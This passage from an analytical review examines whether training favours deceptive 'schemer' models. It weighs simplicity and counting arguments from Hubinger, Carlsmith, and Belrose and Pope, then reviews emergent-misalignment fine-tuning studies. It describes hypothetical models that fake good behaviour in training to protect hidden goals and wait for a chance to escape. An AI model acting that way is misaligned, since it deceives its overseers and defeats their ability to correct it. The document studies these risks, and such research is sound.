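- A corrigibly aligned model aims to find out what people want and do it. Its code has to specify whose wishes count and how to identify them.
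- A deceptive model can have any long-term goal, such as collecting gold coins for ever. It works out from its world model that good behaviour in training will protect this goal, so its code doesn't have to include what the developers want as a goal.

As the intended goal gets more complicated, the code for both aligned models gets longer, while the deceptive model's stays about the same length. Hubinger concludes that above some level of complexity, the deceptive model is the simplest. He adds that it is slower, because every time it acts it has to reason from its goal of gold coins to good behaviour. A bias towards fast algorithms would therefore disfavour it.

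This version assumes that training has low path dependence, so different runs end at essentially the same simple solution whatever happened early on. Hubinger leans slightly towards this view, partly because of grokking and Mingard and colleagues' finding that SGD and random sampling mostly reach the same functions. But that comparison cannot detect differences on unfamiliar inputs, where different runs often disagree, as the copies of BERT did.

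Hubinger makes a separate argument for the case where the path of training affects the final model. Early in training, a model learns rough stand-ins for the intended goal. For example, a game-playing agent may learn to go right because the coin is always at the right-hand edge. Perfecting such a stand-in takes many small improvements, but turning it into a long-term goal might take only one short step. If the model already understands how its training works, that step would improve its behaviour at once. This argument is a conjecture, and it depends on which changes gradient descent can easily make, not on how simple the finished model is.

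### How much a simpler goal would save

Carlsmith accepts that schemers can probably have simpler goals, other things being equal, but argues that the difference is very small. He prefers to measure simplicity by the number of parameters an algorithm uses. A simpler algorithm leaves more parameters free for other work that improves performance. He considers this the most convincing reason for training to favour simplicity.

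His first estimate is of how many parameters a model needs to represent a concept such as honesty. He assumes that a model with a trillion parameters uses at most 1% of them to represent at least 10,000 concepts of this complexity, so each concept takes about a million parameters at most. A schemer whose goal took a single parameter would save no more than 999,999 of them, or about a millionth of the model's capacity.

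Like an honest model, a schemer has to understand honesty, because it could not give its developers the behaviour they want without knowing what that is. A schemer could therefore be simpler only in the link between a concept it already has and the part of the model that guides its actions. Hubinger calls this link a pointer. Carlsmith compares pleasure with *wabi-sabi*, a Japanese ideal of imperfect and impermanent beauty. Wabi-sabi may be harder to learn, but it isn't obvious that someone who understands both needs more machinery to pursue it.

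For his second estimate, Carlsmith supposes that a model has 2^50 concepts that could serve as goals. A 50-bit label is enough to tell them all apart. If each bit takes one parameter, pointing to the intended goal takes at most about 50 more parameters than pointing to the simplest one, which is one part in twenty billion for a model with a trillion parameters.

Whether 50 bits is a small advantage depends on how training selects solutions. If training favours simple solutions because they free up parameters, saving 50 out of a trillion makes no difference. But if training picked each program with a probability of 2^−length, every bit saved would double the probability, and a goal that was 50 bits shorter would be about 10^15 times as likely. Carlsmith does not assume that training works this way. In random networks with seven inputs, a function's probability does fall roughly exponentially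 as its complexity rises, but nobody has measured anything similar for goals.

Carlsmith has other doubts about the argument. A schemer has to work out when to behave and when to stop, which may need extra parameters, so it may differ from an aligned model in more than its goal. A very strong preference for simple goals would also lead to odd predictions. If maximising hydrogen were the simplest long-term goal, training focused entirely on gold coins should still produce models with that goal. Goals that come up in training may be easier for a model to learn, which would avoid this prediction but would also favour the intended goal.

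The same strong preference for simplicity could also remove the motive for scheming. A schemer behaves well so that further training won't change its goal. This would not work if training kept replacing the goal with a simpler one however the model behaved.

### The same reasoning applied to overfitting

Carlsmith bases his own estimate less on simplicity than on a counting argument, the idea that a wide variety of goals would lead to scheming while few would lead to honest good behaviour. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) gives the general form of such arguments: if a space contains many more Xs than Ys, and nothing strongly favours the Ys, then we should expect an X.

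Belrose and Pope object that the same reasoning predicts that neural networks never generalise. Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so about 10^430,096,561 functions fit the examples. Nearly all of them get most other sums wrong, yet real networks learn to add. Networks can also represent the bad functions. Goldstein and colleagues rewarded networks for failing on unseen data and obtained some that fitted the training data almost perfectly but did no better than chance on other data. These were often close in parameter space to the good networks that ordinary training finds.

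In a second parody, Belrose and Pope apply the simplicity argument to overfitting. A network that overfits can do something very simple on every unseen input, such as always answering zero, while a network that generalises has to do something complicated. By this reasoning, simplicity should favour overfitting, but it does not.

The first parody is a good objection to treating all functions as equally likely. The second is weaker, because a network that outputs zero everywhere else still has to store the training answers. In the addition example, storing 992 answers at about 14.3 bits each takes roughly 14,200 bits, far more than a program that adds, so description length favours the network that generalises. A schemer doesn't need to store answers, because it can work out good behaviour from what it knows about its training. The parody therefore lacks the feature that makes Hubinger's argument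 plausible.

Belrose and Pope also argue that the known biases of neural networks count against scheming. Networks tend to learn functions whose output changes gradually with the input, whereas a schemer would have to change its behaviour abruptly when some subtle cue showed that it could get away with it. Deep networks also behave somewhat like collections of shallow ones, which would make long chains of if-then reasoning hard to implement. Neither point is decisive, because adding the word "not" to a question can reverse a language model's answer, and a model that writes out intermediate steps can follow longer chains of reasoning than a single pass through the network allows.

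Their deepest disagreement with Hubinger is about whether a model has a separate goal at all. In their view, a network learns many habits that depend on context, and a goal is a label people use to summarise the resulting behaviour. If so, the three-part sum fails, because the goal has no code of its own in which training could save bits. They illustrate this with a hospital planning system that generates many plans for an operation and picks the one a classifier rates least likely to lead to a lawsuit. If the system searched through more plans, it would find ones that exploit the classifier's mistakes, such as cleaning the operating room for ever and never operating. It would not start scheming against patients' lawyers. The example shows that an explicit objective inside a system need not become the goal of the whole system, but a model trained to complete long tasks by itself might still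 be better described as having a goal.

In the comments under the essay, one reader cited the agent that learned to go right instead of collecting the coin. Moving the coin in a few percent of training levels fixed the problem, although many other rules would also have fitted those levels. Another reader replied that such an agent cannot scheme, so its behaviour in training can distinguish between its possible goals. For a system capable of scheming, almost any long-term goal would fit the training data. Good generalisation in systems that cannot scheme is therefore limited evidence about systems that can.

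### Counting parameter settings instead of functions

Hubinger replied to the essay that a sound counting argument counts the ways to implement a function, not the functions themselves. Suppose the training data are points on a straight line, and every possible program is 100 bits long. If the rule for the line takes 20 bits, the other 80 can be anything, so 2^80 programs draw the line. If memorising the points takes 70 bits, only 30 bits remain to vary what happens elsewhere, so 2^30 programs memorise the points. Programs that draw the line therefore far outnumber programs that memorise the points, even though far more functions memorise the points than follow the line.

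In a neural network, the equivalent of counting programs is measuring the volume of parameter space that produces each function, which gives the prior over functions. With this measure, the counting argument no longer predicts overfitting. Counting programs this way is the same as favouring simple ones, because a program that has to fix fewer bits leaves more of them free and so can be written in more ways. For goals, the count again seems to favour schemers, since an aligned program has to fix all the bits that specify its goal, while most of those bits can take any value in a schemer.

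Belrose answered that this turns the argument into an empirical claim, which could easily be false. Someone would have to show that schemers take up more of a network's parameter space than aligned models do. Belrose proposed making the argument with the Gaussian process that describes very wide networks. Hubinger welcomed that kind of argument, which no one seems to have made successfully, but warned that it is hard to draw conclusions about something like deception from such low-level properties.

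Belrose and Hubinger had also disagreed about whether a network's bias resembles an idealised simplicity prior, which weights every program by 2^−length and ignores how long it takes to run. Some theorists argue that this prior would favour scheming, because a very short program could simulate a whole universe whose inhabitants then manipulate the output. Belrose called simplicity bias good news for alignment, if anything, but did not expect it to be related to Kolmogorov complexity. Hubinger responded that nearly all his hope about networks' inductive biases came from their being unlike a true simplicity prior.

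Both think that real networks differ from the ideal, and fully connected networks' trouble with copying and palindromes supports this view. They disagree about how much we can still learn from the ideal case. If real networks resemble the ideal only weakly, a saving of 50 bits may have very little effect on which goal a network learns.

The choice of simplicity measure matters a great deal here, as a discussion under Hubinger's post *Inductive biases stick around* (2019) shows. The post argues that simplicity will keep mattering as models grow, because a larger model that fits the data perfectly can be simpler than a smaller one that does so. A commenter objected that "simple" can mean smooth or short to describe, and that a function can be one without the other. A tall square wave has a short description but jumps abruptly. The rule "behave well until you can escape, then stop" likewise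 takes one sentence to state but requires a sudden change in behaviour. A bias towards short descriptions would hardly penalise such a rule, whereas a bias towards smoothness would.

Another commenter pointed out that in a basic network, which uses each weight once per pass, every step of a search needs its own weights. A schemer's extra reasoning would then make it more complex as well as slower. The added complexity is probably smaller for a language model that writes out its reasoning, because it reuses the same weights for every word. All these measures apply most naturally to functions of pixels or tokens, so they are hard to extend to goals for the same reason they are hard to extend to honesty.

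### Complex values and simpler near misses

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues worry about a failure that does not involve deception. They imagine developers who write a constitution and thousands of pages of specifications for an AI system, and succeed in making perfectly aligned behaviour the unique solution with the lowest loss. Following all of this might require many special rules, exceptions and moral distinctions, whereas a rough heuristic that complies on most training inputs could need far fewer effective parameters. By the condition for when a simpler solution wins, training could favour the heuristic until there was enough data to justify the more complex solution.

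The near-miss heuristic should be easier to catch than a schemer. A schemer can match the training data perfectly, but the heuristic has a higher loss, so developers could look for it among the examples the model still gets wrong. Compressing a finished model to run on a phone could make the problem worse, according to Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues, because compression sacrifices some accuracy to reduce complexity.

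Their main evidence that trained networks behave this way is the experiment by Carroll and colleagues, in which transformers approached ridge regression before they memorised their training tasks. The experiment supports the mechanism, but the simpler solution was the one that worked on new tasks, which is what most developers would want. It therefore cannot show that aligned behaviour is the complex option.

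That premise may not hold for pretrained models. Human values may be complicated to define from scratch, but a model that has read much of the internet probably already represents concepts such as honesty and helpfulness. Only the added complexity of acting on these concepts should then count, and Carlsmith's estimates suggest that it is small. Chatbots provide some evidence for this. A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay noted that models fine-tuned on English instructions also follow instructions in other languages, which would be surprising if fine-tuning had to create the idea of following instructions.

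However, existing concepts also make it simple to specify goals that are close to the intended one but wrong. A pretrained model that represents honesty probably also represents what a human rater would judge to be honest. In his talk, Hubinger compares this to a duckling that follows the first thing it sees, which is usually but not always its mother. Similarly, a model could learn to do what its developers want or whatever its user says. If both goals are simple to specify, simplicity hardly favours either, and which one the model learns depends on whether the training data include cases where they conflict. Pretraining therefore weakens the claim that alignment is too complex to learn, but does not ensure that a model learns the intended goal.

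### Fine-tuning on bad examples

Fine-tuned language models provide some evidence about whether training reaches a narrow or a broad solution when the data allow both. In 2025, Betley and colleagues took a safety-trained model and fine-tuned it on examples of insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers to unrelated messages such as "I am bored". They called this emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes the discovery as accidental.

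This is a case of underspecification, because the training examples fit both a model that writes insecure code but otherwise behaves as before and one that behaves badly in general. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) report in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* that experts surveyed before the finding of general bad behaviour was published found it highly unexpected.

Researchers usually have another language model score each answer from 0 to 100, once for alignment and once for coherence. A common rule counts an answer as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) also uses this rule. The coherence threshold keeps gibberish from being counted as misaligned.

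Turner, Soligo and colleagues made the effect easier to study with new training sets, including bad medical advice and risky financial advice. The share of coherent answers rose from 67% to 99%. The effect appeared in three families of models, including models with only half a billion parameters, compared with 32 billion in the earlier work. It also appeared when they trained only a single rank-1 adapter, which leaves the original parameters fixed and adds a small trainable change to them. For a matrix with 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, a rank-1 change takes 10,000 numbers instead of 25 million.

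Once a model is pretrained, specifying broad misbehaviour therefore takes little additional information. This fits the idea that the model already contains general concepts that fine-tuning can connect to its behaviour with a small change. It doesn't show that the broad solution is simpler than the narrow one, which might need an equally small change.

### Whether the broad solution is easier to learn

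Soligo and colleagues compared the general and narrow solutions in 2026. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, by Zhang and colleagues, summarises the result as training reaching the general solution much more easily, judging by measures of efficiency and stability. A plausible explanation is that the narrow solution contains an extra condition, since "give bad advice, but only about medicine" is longer than "give bad advice". Needing only a small change to the parameters and tolerating errors in them are also signs of simplicity, though unreliable ones.

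Zhang and colleagues' failure to find a narrow solution by changing the learning schedule is weaker evidence. The apparent differences between their runs shrank steadily as they used more questions, so those differences were probably mostly noise. But a learning schedule only changes the size of the steps at each point in training. It adds nothing to training that would preserve the model's old behaviour elsewhere, so other methods might still find the narrow solution.

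Some of the effect may come from forgetting. Fine-tuning can overwrite a model's earlier safety training, making its answers drift back towards those of the pretrained model. In line with this, Zhang and colleagues found a modest correlation, about 0.3 on average, between the scores of the misaligned and pretrained models on the same questions. They also fine-tuned models on chemistry answers from a website where users vote on them. The lowest-rated answers caused more misalignment, but the highest-rated ones caused some too. A model is unlikely to infer a general rule of harmfulness from good chemistry answers, so a preference for simple rules probably doesn't explain the whole effect.

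### How broad the misbehaviour is

Li and colleagues argue that emergent misalignment spreads much less broadly than its name suggests. They collected 822 real user prompts that a model could answer in a harmful way, and measured how far the original model's internal activity on each prompt was from its average activity on the fine-tuning prompts. After fine-tuning, models gave more harmful answers to prompts that were closer to the training data. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning.

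The figure makes single answers look more predictable than they are, because it averages over groups of up to 20 prompts and uses the layer of each model that gave the best result. The scores a language model gave the answers also correlated only moderately with human scores (0.60). However, the pattern appeared in many layers, so the choice of layer does not explain it.

The format of the training data also mattered. Li and colleagues turned bad medical advice into code that returned the same advice. Changes like this, which kept the content the same, reduced the rate of misaligned answers by 52.5% on average. A model that had learned the simple rule "be harmful" from the content should not have been so sensitive to the format.

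Earlier work suggested that different misaligned models share one internal "misalignment direction", a pattern of activity that researchers can add or remove to change how harmful the answers are. Li and colleagues found a shared direction only among models trained on similar data. In one family of models, the directions from medical and financial advice had an average similarity of 0.77, where 1 means identical, while those from medical advice and insecure code were essentially unrelated, with a similarity of −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model even made its answers worse. *An Emergent Mirage*, which did reproduce broad misalignment, also found only limited evidence of a stable internal signature.

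Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, tracked eight kinds of misbehaviour in eight models and 13 fine-tuning datasets, and found that models with similar overall rates of misalignment could misbehave in very different ways. The usual scores can also fail to distinguish misalignment from a loss of ability. Two models that both count as broadly misaligned may therefore have learned different things, and neither necessarily has a single bad goal.

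These results fit a bias towards smoothness better than a bias towards short programs. A smooth function gives similar outputs for similar inputs, so a harmful habit would spread to prompts that the model represents as similar and weaken as prompts become less similar. Hubinger's argument depends on a bias towards short programs, in which a goal with a short description governs behaviour everywhere.

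The fine-tuned models are not schemers in Carlsmith's sense either. They were trained on examples of bad behaviour and then behaved badly in the open, where a judge could score it. A schemer would come from training that rewarded good behaviour, and would pass the same tests as an aligned model. The spread of harmful habits is also not clearly bad for alignment, because good habits might spread in the same way.

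Hubinger's argument implies that hidden goals should become more common as the intended goal becomes more complicated. Researchers could test this more directly by training models only on good behaviour and varying how complicated the intended goal is between runs. They would need a reliable way to find a hidden goal in a model that behaves well.
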